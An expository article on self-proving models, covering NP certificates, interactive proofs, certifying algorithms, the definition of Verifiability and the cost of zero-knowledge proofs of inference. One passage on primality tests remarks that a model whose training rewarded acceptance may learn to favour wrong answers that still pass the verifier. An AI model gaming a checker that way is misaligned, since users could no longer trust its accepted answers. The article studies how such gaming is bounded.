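# Models that prove their own answers correct: the theory and its practical prospects

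## Checking an answer without redoing the work

A self-proving model is a machine-learning model that gives, with each answer, a proof that a simple and trusted program can check. The user relies on the check of that particular answer and doesn't need to judge how good the model is in general. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues defined self-proving models and gave two methods for training them in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). They presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025). The proofs come from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory a problem needs, and the main ideas behind them are about forty years old.

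Amit and colleagues open with a student who gets stuck on an algebra question before an exam. He asks a large language model, which answers 42. He knows of research in which the model scored 90% on algebra benchmarks, but he still has to decide whether to believe this particular answer.

The 90% is an average over a set of questions, so it predicts how the model will do on many similar questions or on one picked at random. But the student is asking this question because he got stuck on it, and the model may get it wrong every time. Asking for an explanation doesn't establish whether the answer is right, because the model can explain a wrong answer fluently or fail to argue convincingly for a right one. He could work the problem out himself, but then he wouldn't need the model.

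### Certificates and the class NP

Some claims take a great deal of work to establish and very little to check. Barak, Kalai and colleagues (2024), in *On the works of Avi Wigderson*, use the number 1,013,883,390,263,903 and the claim that it has a factor ending in the digit 7. Someone with no better idea than trial division would try 2, then 3, 5, 7 and onwards through the odd numbers, and would meet the first divisor after some 15 million attempts. Someone who receives the line 32,722,259 × 30,984,517 needs one multiplication and a glance at the last digit. (A computer factors a number this small at once. The known methods for ordinary computers give out at a few hundred digits, where multiplication is still easy.)

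Whoever supplies that line is the *prover*, and nobody has to trust the prover. The *verifier* is the trusted procedure that reads the question, the answer and the proof, and accepts or rejects. A proof sent in a single message, with no questions from the verifier, is a *certificate*. The arrangement only makes sense if the verifier does less work than the prover, because a verifier as slow as the prover could do the prover's work itself. In *State of the Art Report*, a survey of verified computation, Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022) ask that the check take much less effort than the computation.

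A second example matters more for the theory. Take a logical formula over variables that can each be true or false:

(a or b or not c) and (not a or b or d) and (a or c or not d)

The problem is to decide whether any setting of the variables makes the whole formula true. Such a setting is called a *satisfying assignment*. Here a = true and b = true works, whatever c and d are, and anyone can confirm this by reading the three brackets in turn. With 100 variables there are 2^100 settings, roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros, and every known method needs an impractically long search on some formulas. Checking a proposed assignment still takes only one pass through the brackets.

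NP is the class of yes/no questions that behave like this. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³; 2^n grows faster than any such power. Formally, a question is in NP if it has a polynomial-time verifier that accepts at least one certificate for every input whose answer is "yes" and none for any input whose answer is "no". The certificate's length must be at most polynomial in n. P is the class of questions that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time without a certificate. Whether P and NP are the same class is a famous open problem.

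The definition covers only "yes" answers, so it doesn't guarantee a short certificate that a formula has no satisfying assignment. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Wang, 2025) makes the same point with routes through a network that visit every junction exactly once. Such a route serves as its own certificate, but nobody knows of a short certificate that a network has no such route, and ruling out the candidates one by one could take exponential time. Factoring avoids this difficulty because the complete list of prime factors settles negative claims too, since a fast test can confirm that each factor is prime and no number has two such lists. For satisfiability, most researchers doubt that short certificates of "no" exist.

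### Asking random questions

Shafi Goldwasser, who later co-wrote the self-proving models paper, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff got past this obstacle by changing what counts as a proof. They let the verifier toss coins and question the prover, in exchange for a tiny chance of error. The result is an *interactive proof*, a protocol in which the verifier asks random questions before it decides. According to Barak and colleagues, the three had their definitions in 1982, but it took three years for a conference to accept the paper.

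The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the vertices of the first can produce the second. The renaming is a certificate that the graphs are isomorphic. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* that nobody knows a certificate that two graphs are not isomorphic that is easy to check in every case, so it remains open whether graph non-isomorphism is in NP.

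Suppose G0 is a hexagon and G1 is a pair of separate triangles. Both have six vertices and six edges, and two edges meet at every vertex, so these counts don't distinguish them. The prover claims that the graphs are not isomorphic. One round of the protocol goes as follows.

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret and picks G0 or G1 accordingly.
2. It renames the vertices of that graph at random and sends the shuffled graph, H, to the prover.
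3. The prover replies with 0 or 1, naming the graph from which H came.
4. The verifier compares the reply with its coin and rejects at once if they differ.

After 20 correct replies in a row, with a fresh coin and a fresh shuffle each time, the verifier accepts.

If the claim is true, H is isomorphic to exactly one of the two graphs, and a prover with enough computing power can always determine which. For the hexagon and the triangles, the prover only needs to check whether H is a single connected piece. If the claim is false, the two graphs are isomorphic, so a random shuffle of G0 and a random shuffle of G1 are equally likely to produce any given H. H therefore carries no information about the coin flip, and more computing power does not help. A cheating prover can only guess, so it is right half the time and survives 20 independent rounds with probability 2^-20, a little under one in a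 million.

The verifier only shuffled and compared, and never had to work out whether the graphs match. It did have to keep its coin hidden, because a prover who could see the coin would pass every round whatever the graphs were. Shu and colleagues make this secrecy an explicit condition of their setting. For a similar reason, the record of the conversation is not convincing to anyone else. Anyone can fake such a record by tossing the coins first and then writing down the matching replies, so a sceptical third party would have to run the protocol again with their own coins. A certificate, in contrast, is equally convincing to every reader.

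Interaction adds nothing unless the verifier uses randomness. If the verifier's questions are predictable, the prover can work out the whole conversation beforehand and send it as a single message, which is a certificate in the sense of NP.

The first published interactive proofs, from 1985, followed the same pattern with numbers. A number a is a *quadratic residue* modulo n if it leaves the same remainder as some perfect square when divided by n. To check a claim that a is not a quadratic residue, the verifier picks a random number r, flips a coin to choose between sending r² and a·r² modulo n, and asks the prover which one it sent. If a is not a residue, a powerful prover can tell the two kinds of message apart. If a is a residue, both are random squares modulo n, so the prover can only guess.

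Certificates for non-isomorphism exist in practice. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) describes one kind, a list of rule applications that a program checks one by one. However, there is no guarantee that such a list stays short for every pair of graphs.

### Completeness and soundness

Two properties make a verifier worth trusting. To state them, write F* for the *ground truth*, the function that assigns to every question x its correct answer F*(x). This is the form in which Amit and colleagues use them:

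- *Completeness.* There is a prover P*, the honest prover, such that for every question x the verifier accepts the correct answer F*(x) with probability 1 when it interacts with P*.
- *Soundness.* For every prover P, every question x and every wrong answer y, the verifier accepts y with probability at most s.

The number s is the *soundness error*. One round of the graph protocol has s = 1/2, and k rounds have s = 2^-k. Textbook definitions often require only an error of at most 1/2 or 1/3, because repetition can make it arbitrarily small. Shu and colleagues, who built a set of proof tasks for language models, require their verifiers to have an error of at most 2^-23, about one in eight million. Some definitions also allow the honest prover to fail occasionally. An NP certificate is the special case with one message and s = 0.

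Completeness needs only one prover that succeeds, whereas soundness has to hold against every prover, including those with unlimited computing power and a copy of the verifier's code. The source of the probability matters more for the student with his 42. It comes from the coins that the verifier tosses during the check (and from the prover's own, if it uses any), and neither property involves a distribution of questions. The bound s therefore holds for every question, even one picked to cause trouble, whereas a benchmark score describes a typical question.

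Adi Shamir showed in a 1992 paper that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those a computer can solve in *polynomial space*, meaning with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. This result is known as IP = PSPACE. Memory is a much milder limit than time because a computer can reuse it. A program can step through all 2^100 settings of a formula's 100 variables with little more than a 100-bit counter, although it would take an absurdly long time. The claim that a formula has no satisfying assignment, which has no known short certificate, therefore has an interactive proof, and the verifier still runs in polynomial time. Amit and colleagues rely on this theorem when they describe their framework as general. However, the theorem allows the honest prover unlimited computing time, which no real model has.

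### Programs that return a witness

Al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra already had a partial test for checking a multiplication. The modern approach began with *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989; full journal version 1995). Blum and Kannan wanted to check a program's output on a single input without proving that the program is correct in general. Their *program checker* is a randomised procedure that may also run the program on other inputs. It accepts with high probability if the program is correct on every input, and rejects with high probability if the program is wrong on the input being checked. If the program is right on that input but wrong on others, the checker may accept or reject.

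Blum and Kannan mostly left programs unchanged and checked them using only their output. In *Certifying Algorithms* (2010), McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues propose changing the program itself. A *certifying algorithm* returns a certificate, which they call a witness, with every output. Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor shows how small the change can be. For 252 and 198, the ordinary version returns 18. The extended version also returns the numbers 4 and −5, which satisfy 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Without knowing how the program found 4 and −5, a user can check that equation and check that 18 divides both 252 and 198. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 must divide the left-hand side of the equation, and therefore 18, so none can be larger than 18.

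A bug persuaded Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher that programs should justify their answers. They maintained LEDA, a popular library of graph and geometry algorithms. From 1991 it included a program that tested whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper with no two edges crossing. They had tried the program on a small number of graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had declared non-planar, together with a drawing of it without crossings. They took some days to find the mistake, which was in their implementation and not in the published algorithm. The program already supplied an embedding of the graph in the plane with each "yes" answer, but it gave no evidence for a "no". Users believed the "no" answers partly because the algorithm was well known to be correct.

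They fixed this by having the program justify a "no" as well. Kuratowski proved that every non-planar graph contains one of two small patterns, either five vertices all joined to each other or three vertices each joined to the same three others, possibly with edges stretched into longer paths. The new program output the pattern it found. Kuratowski's theorem guarantees completeness, but the user doesn't need it to trust the "no". Soundness only requires understanding why neither pattern fits in the plane, which takes a few lines. The running time of the first certifying version grew as the square of the graph's size, while the old test's grew in proportion to it. They later found a certifying version as fast as the old test.

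In his lecture slides *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn claims that he and Näher were the first to build a large library on the concept, in 1995, though he doesn't claim to have invented it. He dates the name to 2003. According to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019), the group reimplemented all of LEDA's algorithms in this style. By 2010, McConnell and colleagues could count more than a hundred certifying algorithms. Users of such an algorithm rely on its verifier, which is usually far simpler than the program whose output it checks. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) adds formal proofs that the verifiers themselves are correct.

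Certificates also help with testing. Ordinary tests, including benchmarks with answer keys, need inputs whose correct output somebody already knows. If a program returns a certificate with each answer, every input it receives serves as a test, even when nobody knows the correct answer in advance.

### A prover that nobody wrote

A trained model can serve as the prover without any change to the definition of soundness. That definition covers every possible prover, so it applies however large the model is and however it was trained. The difficulties all concern completeness.

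The programmers who wrote LEDA's planarity test could read their code and find the faulty part, and the algorithm they were implementing was correct. A language model has no such algorithm behind it, and because training sets its parameters, no one can point to the line that produced a wrong answer. McConnell and colleagues prove that every deterministic program can return certificates, at least on legitimate inputs, with no more than a constant-factor loss of speed, but their construction starts from a formal proof that the program is correct. No such proof exists for a model that gets a tenth of its questions wrong, so it has to learn to produce certificates through training, as it learns to answer.

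A trained model will also be imperfect, so rejections are part of normal use. With a correct certifying program, by contrast, the user never sees a rejection, and if one occurs, the program has a bug to repair. The student whose verifier rejects the 42 can only ask again or look for a better model. The completeness property doesn't help him much, since it concerns the honest prover P*, and Amit and colleagues point out that classical theory guarantees nothing for a prover that is almost honest. In the graph protocol, a prover that names the right graph 95% of the time, independently in each round, gets through all 20 rounds in only about 36% of attempts, although its claim is true. A verifier that allows up to three wrong replies would accept the same prover about 98% of the time. However, a cheat's chances would rise from one in a million to about one in 780, and more rounds would be needed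 to bring them back down.

So the guarantee for a self-proving model has two parts. The first is that the verifier rejects wrong answers on every input, up to the soundness error, which a person can prove once by analysing the verifier's design. The second is how often the verifier accepts the model's own answers, on average over a stated distribution of questions. Amit and colleagues call this the model's *Verifiability*, and it still has to be measured.

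## What a self-proving model is

Verifiability builds on two older notions, the accuracy of a model and the soundness of a verifier. Amit and colleagues define all three in the same setting. Questions and answers are finite sequences of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. A model maps each sequence to another using numerical parameters that training adjusts. The mapping may be random, as when a chatbot answers the same question differently the second time. The model's answer y to a question x is therefore one draw from a range of possible answers.

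### Three definitions

*Correctness* is benchmark accuracy made precise. Let μ be a distribution of questions and F* the ground truth, which assigns one correct answer to each. A model is *c-correct* with respect to μ if

Pr[y = F*(x)] ≥ c,

where x is a random question from μ and y is the model's answer to it. The student's model, with its 90%, is 0.9-correct if the benchmark questions are a fair sample from μ.

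A *verifier* for F* with soundness error s is a randomised polynomial-time program V that is complete and sound in the classical sense. V receives x and y, sends the prover a query and reads its reply in each of R rounds, then accepts or rejects. V has access only to the prover's replies, not to its parameters. Each reply may depend on everything that came before it. A person designs V for one particular F*.

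*Verifiability* brings in the model as the prover. Fix V and μ. The Verifiability of a model is

Pr[V accepts y as the answer to x after questioning the model],

where x again comes from μ and y is the model's own answer. The probability covers the choice of question, the model's randomness and the verifier's coins. A model whose Verifiability is at least b is *b-self-proving* with respect to V and μ.

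The model therefore answers first and then has to prove its answer correct. Paradise (2026), one of the paper's four authors, explains the motivation in *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture at MIT. In the classical picture, completeness only asserts that an honest prover exists, so someone who has trained a model to answer questions still has to find a prover for its answers. Paradise's solution is to train one model to do both. The model commits to y before V's first query, so it can't choose an answer to suit the verifier's random coins.

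A self-proving model is formally the same kind of object as any other model, and no feature of its architecture makes it self-proving. The property depends on the verifier, so the same network could be 0.9-self-proving for one verifier and have every proof rejected by another that expects a different format.

The formula for Verifiability doesn't include the ground truth F*, so once someone has proved that V is a verifier for F*, anyone can estimate a model's Verifiability without an answer key. They draw questions from μ, run the model and the verifier on each, and calculate the fraction that the verifier accepts. If the true value is 90%, an estimate from 1,000 questions will usually be within two percentage points of it.

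### Every input and the average

| Property | Belongs to | Holds for | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | the verifier | every question, with one honest prover | mathematical proof |
| Soundness | the verifier | every question, every wrong answer, every prover | mathematical proof |
| Correctness | the model | questions from μ, on average | a test with an answer key |
| Verifiability | the model, for a given verifier | questions from μ, on average | a test without an answer key |

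If a company replaces its model with a cheaper one, or an attacker replaces it, soundness still holds because it never depended on the model. Verifiability may fall sharply, but the user will notice because V will start rejecting. The same is true if the model stays the same but the questions change.

V rejects each incorrect output of any model with probability at least 1 − s, although Amit and colleagues write in their abstract that it detects "all" of them. This guarantee requires a proof that V is sound, and Paradise observes that the verifiers used so far have rarely been provably sound. Without such a proof, a low rate of false acceptances is a measured average that holds only for the provers tested.

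High Verifiability implies high correctness. Every answer that V accepts is either right or wrong, so

b ≤ Pr[accepted and right] + Pr[accepted and wrong].

The first term is at most the model's correctness c. The second is at most s, because soundness caps the acceptance of a wrong answer on every question and so also on average. Hence b ≤ c + s, or

c ≥ b − s.

A slightly more careful argument gives a better bound. V can accept a wrong answer only when the model gives one, which happens with probability 1 − c, so the second term is at most s(1 − c), and therefore c ≥ (b − s)/(1 − s). For b = 0.9 and s = 1/3, the simple bound guarantees that 57% of answers are right, and the sharper one guarantees 85%. If s is instead one in a million, both guarantee about 90%.

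A model can be correct without being self-proving. If it always gives the right answer but sends no proofs, a verifier that requires a proof will reject every answer.

### A proof for the greatest common divisor

Amit and colleagues tested their ideas with a verifier that is simple enough to analyse completely. A question is a pair of positive whole numbers x0 and x1, and F* gives their greatest common divisor. The proof consists of two whole numbers z0 and z1, which may be negative and which mathematicians call Bézout coefficients. V asks no questions and accepts the answer y if two conditions hold:

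- z0·x0 + z1·x1 = y;
- y divides both x0 and x1.

The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and the coefficients 1 and −1 prove it. V computes 212 − 159 = 53, then confirms that 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53. V would also accept the coefficients −2 and 3, since −424 + 477 = 53. The check takes two multiplications, an addition and two divisions, no matter how many steps Euclid's method needs to find the answer.

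Suppose a prover claims that the answer is 51. Dividing 212 by 51 leaves a remainder of 8, and dividing 159 by 51 leaves a remainder of 6, so V rejects the claim, whatever coefficients come with it.

The answer 1 is harder to dismiss, because 1 does divide both numbers. Here the equation catches the error. For any coefficients,

212·z0 + 159·z1 = 53 × (4·z0 + 3·z1),

which is a multiple of 53 and so can't equal 1. An answer that is too large fails differently. The coefficients 2 and −2 produce 106, and 106 even divides 212, but it doesn't divide 159.

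The argument behind the certifying version of Euclid's method shows that no wrong answer has a proof for any pair of numbers, so s = 0 and V needs no coins. This requires y to be positive, a condition Amit and colleagues leave implicit. Otherwise V would accept the answer −53 with the coefficients −1 and 1, since −53 also divides both numbers.

Euclid's method finds the coefficients quickly, so nobody needs a neural network for this task. The task is a useful test case because a trained model can get the divisor right and the coefficients wrong.

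### What an accepted answer is worth

Soundness bounds how likely V is to accept an answer if it is wrong. When V accepts, the user wants to know a different probability, which is how likely the answer is to be wrong. To bound that, the user also needs to know how often the model is wrong and how often it proves its answer when it is right.

Take 300 questions and a verifier with s = 1/3, a value that some textbook definitions allow. Suppose the model answers 180 questions correctly with a good proof (60%), 90 correctly with a bad proof, and 30 wrongly (10%). V accepts the 180. It may also accept a third of the 30 wrong answers, so about 10. Then 10 of the 190 accepted answers are wrong, or about 5%. In general, if the model is right and proves it with probability p and is wrong with probability w, the share of wrong answers among those accepted is at most

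s·w / (p + s·w).

In practice the user may know only s and the overall acceptance rate. The same 190 acceptances could come from a much worse model that answers 135 questions correctly, proves all of those, and answers 165 incorrectly, of which the verifier accepts 55. In that case 29% of the accepted answers are wrong, the highest share consistent with the two known figures.

Even these shares are averages over questions. If the model always gets the student's question wrong, a small s makes acceptance rare, but any accepted answer to that question is still wrong.

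A small s solves this problem. With s = 2^-23, the limit that Shu and colleagues set for their verifiers, the share of wrong answers in the first example drops from 5% to about one in 50 million. With s = 0, as for the greatest common divisor, every accepted answer is correct, so the user doesn't need to know anything about the model.

Tests for prime numbers have the same two probabilities, which can differ enormously. Hurd (2003), working on a formal proof about one such test, points out that the chance that a number is prime, given that it passed, depends on the set it was chosen from and how common primes are in that set. An older and simpler test picks a random b and accepts n if dividing b^(n−1) by n leaves remainder 1. *The probability that a random probable prime is composite* (1989) shows that if a random odd number up to 10^100 passes this test, the chance that it is not prime is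 below 2.77 × 10^-8.

The test nevertheless has almost no soundness, because some composite numbers, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every b that shares no factor with them. When their prime factors are large, nearly every b meets that condition. The test is reliable for numbers picked at random but nearly useless for numbers supplied by someone who may have chosen them to pass. A trained model's answers are more like the second kind, especially if its training rewarded acceptance, since it may have learned to favour exactly those wrong answers that pass.

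Researchers also measure the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones in *selective prediction*, where a system answers some questions and abstains from the rest. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) compare the guarantee available there with soundness. Labelled examples can bound a selective predictor's error rate on new cases from the same distribution. Soundness needs no labelled examples and covers each false claim separately, but it doesn't supply that error rate. Zhang and colleagues also design a protocol in which a person checks a model's claim piece by piece and a score rises with each passed check. They note that the score is not the probability that the claim is true.

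### Asking again

Amit and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who needs an answer in a high-risk setting. If V rejects, they suggest that she generate another answer or find a better model. Generating more answers increases the risk of ending up with a wrong one, because each attempt adds a chance, of at most s, that V accepts a wrong answer. Over k attempts, with fresh coins for each, the total risk is at most k·s.

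This is the opposite of the repetition that makes interactive proofs reliable. In the graph protocol the prover had to pass all 20 rounds, so the error shrank to 2^-20, or about one in a million. Alice stops at the first success, so her error grows with each attempt she allows. If she allows 1,000 attempts with that protocol, the bound on her error rises to about one in a thousand. Ten more rounds per attempt would bring it back to about one in a million, because each round halves s.

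With s = 1/3, repeated attempts quickly become dangerous. Suppose the model in the 300-question example is consistent, so that it repeats its bad proofs and wrong answers however often the user asks. The 180 good proofs all pass at the first attempt, so later attempts can only add wrong answers. After three attempts, V may have accepted about 21 of the 30 wrong answers, which makes more than 10% of all accepted answers wrong. A user who never gives up would eventually accept all 30, making one in seven accepted answers wrong.

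A less consistent model may produce a good proof on the second attempt, so asking again is worth the risk. It is sensible to fix the number of attempts, k, beforehand and choose a verifier for which k·s is still tolerable. For the greatest common divisor, s is 0, so k·s is also 0 and Alice can ask as often as she likes.

### Rejected answers and easy questions

If a model answers 53 for 212 and 159 but sends the coefficients 1 and 1, its answer is right but its proof is invalid, and V correctly rejects it because 212 + 159 is 371, not 53.

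So a rejection is weak evidence that the answer is wrong, and how weak depends on the model. One of the small transformers that Amit and colleagues trained on this task got 98.8% of its answers right but proved only 60.3%. Because s = 0 here, the verifier rejected every wrong answer, but about 97% of the answers it rejected were right.

The user can also give a rejected answer to another prover, since soundness holds whoever supplies the proof. For 53, a few lines of code running the extended Euclidean algorithm would produce correct coefficients, and V would accept.

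Verifiability doesn't separate these two kinds of failure. When s = 0 it is a product:

Verifiability = Pr[right] × Pr[proved, given that it is right].

A model that is right 60% of the time and always proves its correct answers has the same Verifiability as one that is always right and proves 60% of its answers. They need different fixes, since an additional prover would help only the second model. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) argues for separating correctness from the ability to prove correct answers. It defines a *checkable* prover as one that convinces the verifier whenever its answer is correct and never succeeds in proving a wrong answer. The definition deliberately doesn't require the model to be correct, because a model can realistically be wrong on some problems and give correct, checkable proofs on others. This description is more informative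 for someone improving a model, while a user who just wants an answer with a proof cares about the product of the two rates, which is Verifiability.

High Verifiability can also come from easy questions. Suppose a model for greatest common divisors always returns the smaller of the two numbers, with coefficient 1 for that number and 0 for the other. V accepts exactly when the smaller number divides the larger. For 212 and 159, the model returns 159, and V rejects because 159 doesn't divide 212. If the smaller number divides the larger in 90% of the pairs drawn from μ, the model is 0.9-self-proving, although it can't prove any answer for the remaining pairs, where help would be worth having. The model still meets the definition, and the user never accepts a wrong answer.

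If a group of questions makes up a share g of μ, then V rejects at most a fraction (1 − b)/g of the model's answers in that group. With b = 0.95, this limit is 25% for a group that makes up a fifth of the questions. For a group that makes up a twentieth, it is 100%, so the model may fail on all of them. The student's question almost necessarily belongs to such a group, since he only asks about problems on which he got stuck.

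The obvious response is to measure Verifiability on the questions people actually bring, which is easier than measuring accuracy on them because it needs no answer key. Verifiability is still an average, so the model may fail on the student's own question. If it does, he will see a rejection, whereas an ordinary model would have given him a wrong answer without warning.

### Approximate answers and several correct ones

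So far each question has had one correct answer, and every other answer has been equally wrong. Amit and colleagues relax both assumptions with a *loss function* ℓ(x, y), a number between 0 and 1 that measures how wrong the answer y to question x is. A loss of 0 means y is exactly right. The threshold λ is the largest loss the user will tolerate. A model is *(c, λ)-correct* if its answers have a loss of at most λ with probability at least c.

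Their example is counting the primes up to a given number x below a billion. The loss is the distance between the answer y and the true count, divided by a billion to keep it below 1. Answers above a billion get a loss of 1. A user who can accept an error of 2 sets λ to 2 × 10^-9.

The verifier's two properties change in different ways:

- Completeness applies only to exactly correct answers, with loss 0. The honest prover must always get these accepted.
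- Soundness applies only to answers whose loss is above λ. No prover can get one of these accepted with probability greater than s.

There are 25 primes up to 100. With a tolerance of 2, the honest prover must be able to prove 25, and V must reject 22 or 28 except with probability s. Neither property applies to 23, 24, 26 and 27, so V may accept or reject them. An accepted answer is therefore within the tolerance, up to the soundness error, but a rejected answer may be too. The definition of Verifiability is unchanged, and the earlier argument now shows that a b-self-proving model gives an answer within the tolerance with probability at least b − s. The definitions reduce to the original ones if the loss is 0 for the correct answer and 1 for all others.

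Amit and colleagues relate this version to *interactive proofs of proximity*, where the loss is the fraction of y that would have to change to make it correct. Complexity theorists introduced those proofs to study verifiers that run in less time than it takes to read their whole input. Here the aim is to allow nearly correct answers, which are often good enough for people who use machine learning.

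The same device handles questions with several correct answers. The ground truth becomes a *relation*, a list of acceptable question-answer pairs, and the loss is 0 exactly for the pairs on the list. For example, the formula with a, b, c and d from the discussion of NP has at least four satisfying assignments, and a model may return any of them.

Some questions then have no correct answer, such as a request for a satisfying assignment when the formula has none. A sound verifier almost always rejects on such questions, so they limit Verifiability. If a fifth of the formulas in μ have no satisfying assignment and s is tiny, even a perfect model can't get much above 80%. The designer can raise this limit by permitting "unsatisfiable" as an answer, but the model then has to prove unsatisfiability, for which no short certificate is known.

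## Certifying an answer, a computation or a whole model

A verifier for the greatest common divisor checks an answer and ignores where it came from. Other kinds of proof concern the network itself, and it is easy to mistake one kind for another. Suppose a company sells access to a network for greatest common divisors. A customer sends 212 and 159, and the network returns 51. The company might offer a proof of any of these claims:

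- 51 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159.
- The company's own network produced 51 from 212 and 159.
- The network is right on at least 99% of the pairs that customers send.
- The network is right on every pair.

The claim about the divisor is false, so a sound verifier rejects it. The claims about the network's origin and average accuracy may both still be true.

### Proving which network produced the answer

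A provider can save money by secretly running a smaller model than the one it advertises. *zkGPT* addresses this problem with a system for proving what a language model computed. Such *proofs of inference* show that a particular network gave a particular output for a particular input. They are usually *zero-knowledge*, meaning they reveal nothing about the network's weights beyond the truth of the claim.

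*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how this works. The company first publishes a *commitment* to its weights, a short fingerprint that fixes them. It can later *open* the commitment, that is, prove that a value it reveals agrees with the fingerprint. For each question, it runs the network, records every intermediate value, and proves that these values satisfy the equations that define the network. All the arithmetic is done in a finite field, for example the whole numbers modulo a large prime p.

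Most of the equations come from matrix multiplication, where every entry is a long sum of products. The *sumcheck protocol* lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up. Take a neuron with weights 2, 5, 1, 3 and inputs 1, 0, 4, 2. Its output is 2 + 0 + 4 + 6 = 12. The prover cuts both lists in half and blends the halves with a variable r:

- the weights (2, 5) and (1, 3) become (2 − r, 5 − 2r);
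- the inputs (1, 0) and (4, 2) become (1 + 3r, 2r).

The prover multiplies the blended lists entry by entry, adds the products, and sends the resulting polynomial, 2 + 15r − 7r². At r = 0 this equals 2, the first half of the sum, and at r = 1 it equals 10, the second half. The verifier checks that 2 + 10 = 12 and picks a random r, say 5. The polynomial equals −98 there, and the prover now has to show that −98 is the sum of only two products, (−3 × 16) + (−5 × 10).

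A prover who claims an output of 13 must send a different quadratic. Two different quadratics agree at at most two points, so a random r almost always leaves the prover with a new false claim about a sum half as long. A sum of a million products shrinks to a single product in 20 rounds, and a false claim survives with probability at most 40/p. The verifier checks the last product against opened commitments or against the proof for the previous layer. For functions that are not sums of products, such as exponentials, the prover shows that every input-output pair it used is in a table of permitted pairs.

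Many systems derive the random choices from a hash of the prover's messages, which turns the conversation into a single message that anyone can check. A prover with unlimited computing power could then search for messages that lead to choices that let a false claim pass. A proof system that is sound only against provers with limited computing power is called an *argument*, and these proofs of inference are arguments. The verifier for greatest common divisors is sound even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

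The network did return 51, so the proof that it returned 51 is valid. If an employee noticed the mistake and changed the answer to 53, the proof would fail even though the new answer would be right. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) includes a similar test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The verifier rejected the output when a single token was changed after the proof was made.

### What proofs of inference cost

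Xia and colleagues used the prover zkLLM to time proofs for one layer of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. For a prompt of 2,048 tokens, the proof took 47.8 seconds, 249 times as long as running the layer without one. For 1,024 tokens, it took 341 times as long. At 47.8 seconds per layer, all 32 layers would need about 25 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for the entire model, so absolute times depend heavily on the set-up. It also reports that checking the proof took 2.36 seconds.

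The reported slowdown varies just as much for other provers. The survey by Xia and colleagues quotes a range from 24 to about 1,000 times for DeepProve. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites 71 to 93 times for FlashProve, relative to the time the model needs to process its prompt. On GPT-2, *ZKTorch* (2025) reports 599 seconds and zkGPT reports 21.8 seconds, on different hardware.

Older estimates for long answers look much worse. *DiFR* (2025) repeats a calculation that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. That calculation assumes a separate full proof for each token, whereas newer systems prove the whole answer at once. DeepProve reaches 174 tokens a minute this way, and checking the proof takes at most 3.7 seconds, but the model is GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The company Attestable claims 53 tokens a second for a model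 with 31 billion parameters. As of 12 August 2026, it had not named its proof system or published anything that would let outsiders repeat the benchmark, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a page by the IT firm noze.

Proving only part of the computation takes less work. *Seal, Then Sample* cuts a run of the small model TinyLlama into 47 chunks and proves the two end chunks plus five others picked at random. This takes 22% of the time of a full proof, but if a single middle chunk is wrong, the sample has only an 11% chance of including it. Song's system also samples, and with its default settings a provider can skip just under half of the committed computation on every response and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to a tenth takes about 6.6 times as much proving work. Such sampling is meant to catch a provider who runs a cheaper model for whole responses, and it gives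 much less assurance about any single step.

A complete proof can also cover less than it appears to. Most provers work on a version of the network that uses whole numbers instead of the usual floating-point numbers, and Song notes that the two versions diverge on long texts and where two next tokens are almost equally likely. A commitment also fixes the weights without showing that they are good. A provider can choose weights that reduce a large network to a much smaller one, and the proof still passes, so Xia and colleagues conclude that a proof of correct inference doesn't show that a large model ran.

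### Scores with a proof attached

Proofs of inference make more sense where the parties dispute the provider's word. A *reward model* is a network that scores responses so that developers can use the scores to train chat models. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) imagine a marketplace that pays workers according to such scores. A worker who gets a low score would want to know that the provider didn't use a cheaper model or return the score for someone else's response.

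A plain proof of inference doesn't establish details such as which request, model and numerical settings were used. Liao and colleagues took one such proof and tried six kinds of substitution in these details. The proof remained valid each time because the details were never part of the claim it proved. Their own system includes them in the claim, and it rejected all six kinds of substitution.

For models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the provider needs 50 to 206 seconds to produce a proof in the four settings with complete timings, and an auditor needs 2 to 5 seconds to check one. That is fast enough to settle a payment later, but too slow for every score to wait for its proof. Most of the provider's time goes into linking the computation to the committed weights. The proof covers the whole-number version of the model, which picks a different winner from the original in 1% to 6.5% of comparisons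 between two responses.

Liao and colleagues state that they don't prove that the reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned. If it gives flattering answers high scores, those scores will still have valid proofs.

### Proving that a model is accurate on average

The customer who received 51 might ask for evidence of the network's general quality. The obvious way to get it is to test the network, and a proof of inference can make it harder to cheat on the test. With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), an auditor picks the inputs and the company proves that its committed model reaches the claimed result on them, so the company can't substitute a better model for the test. The proof takes about 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and a 512-token challenge.

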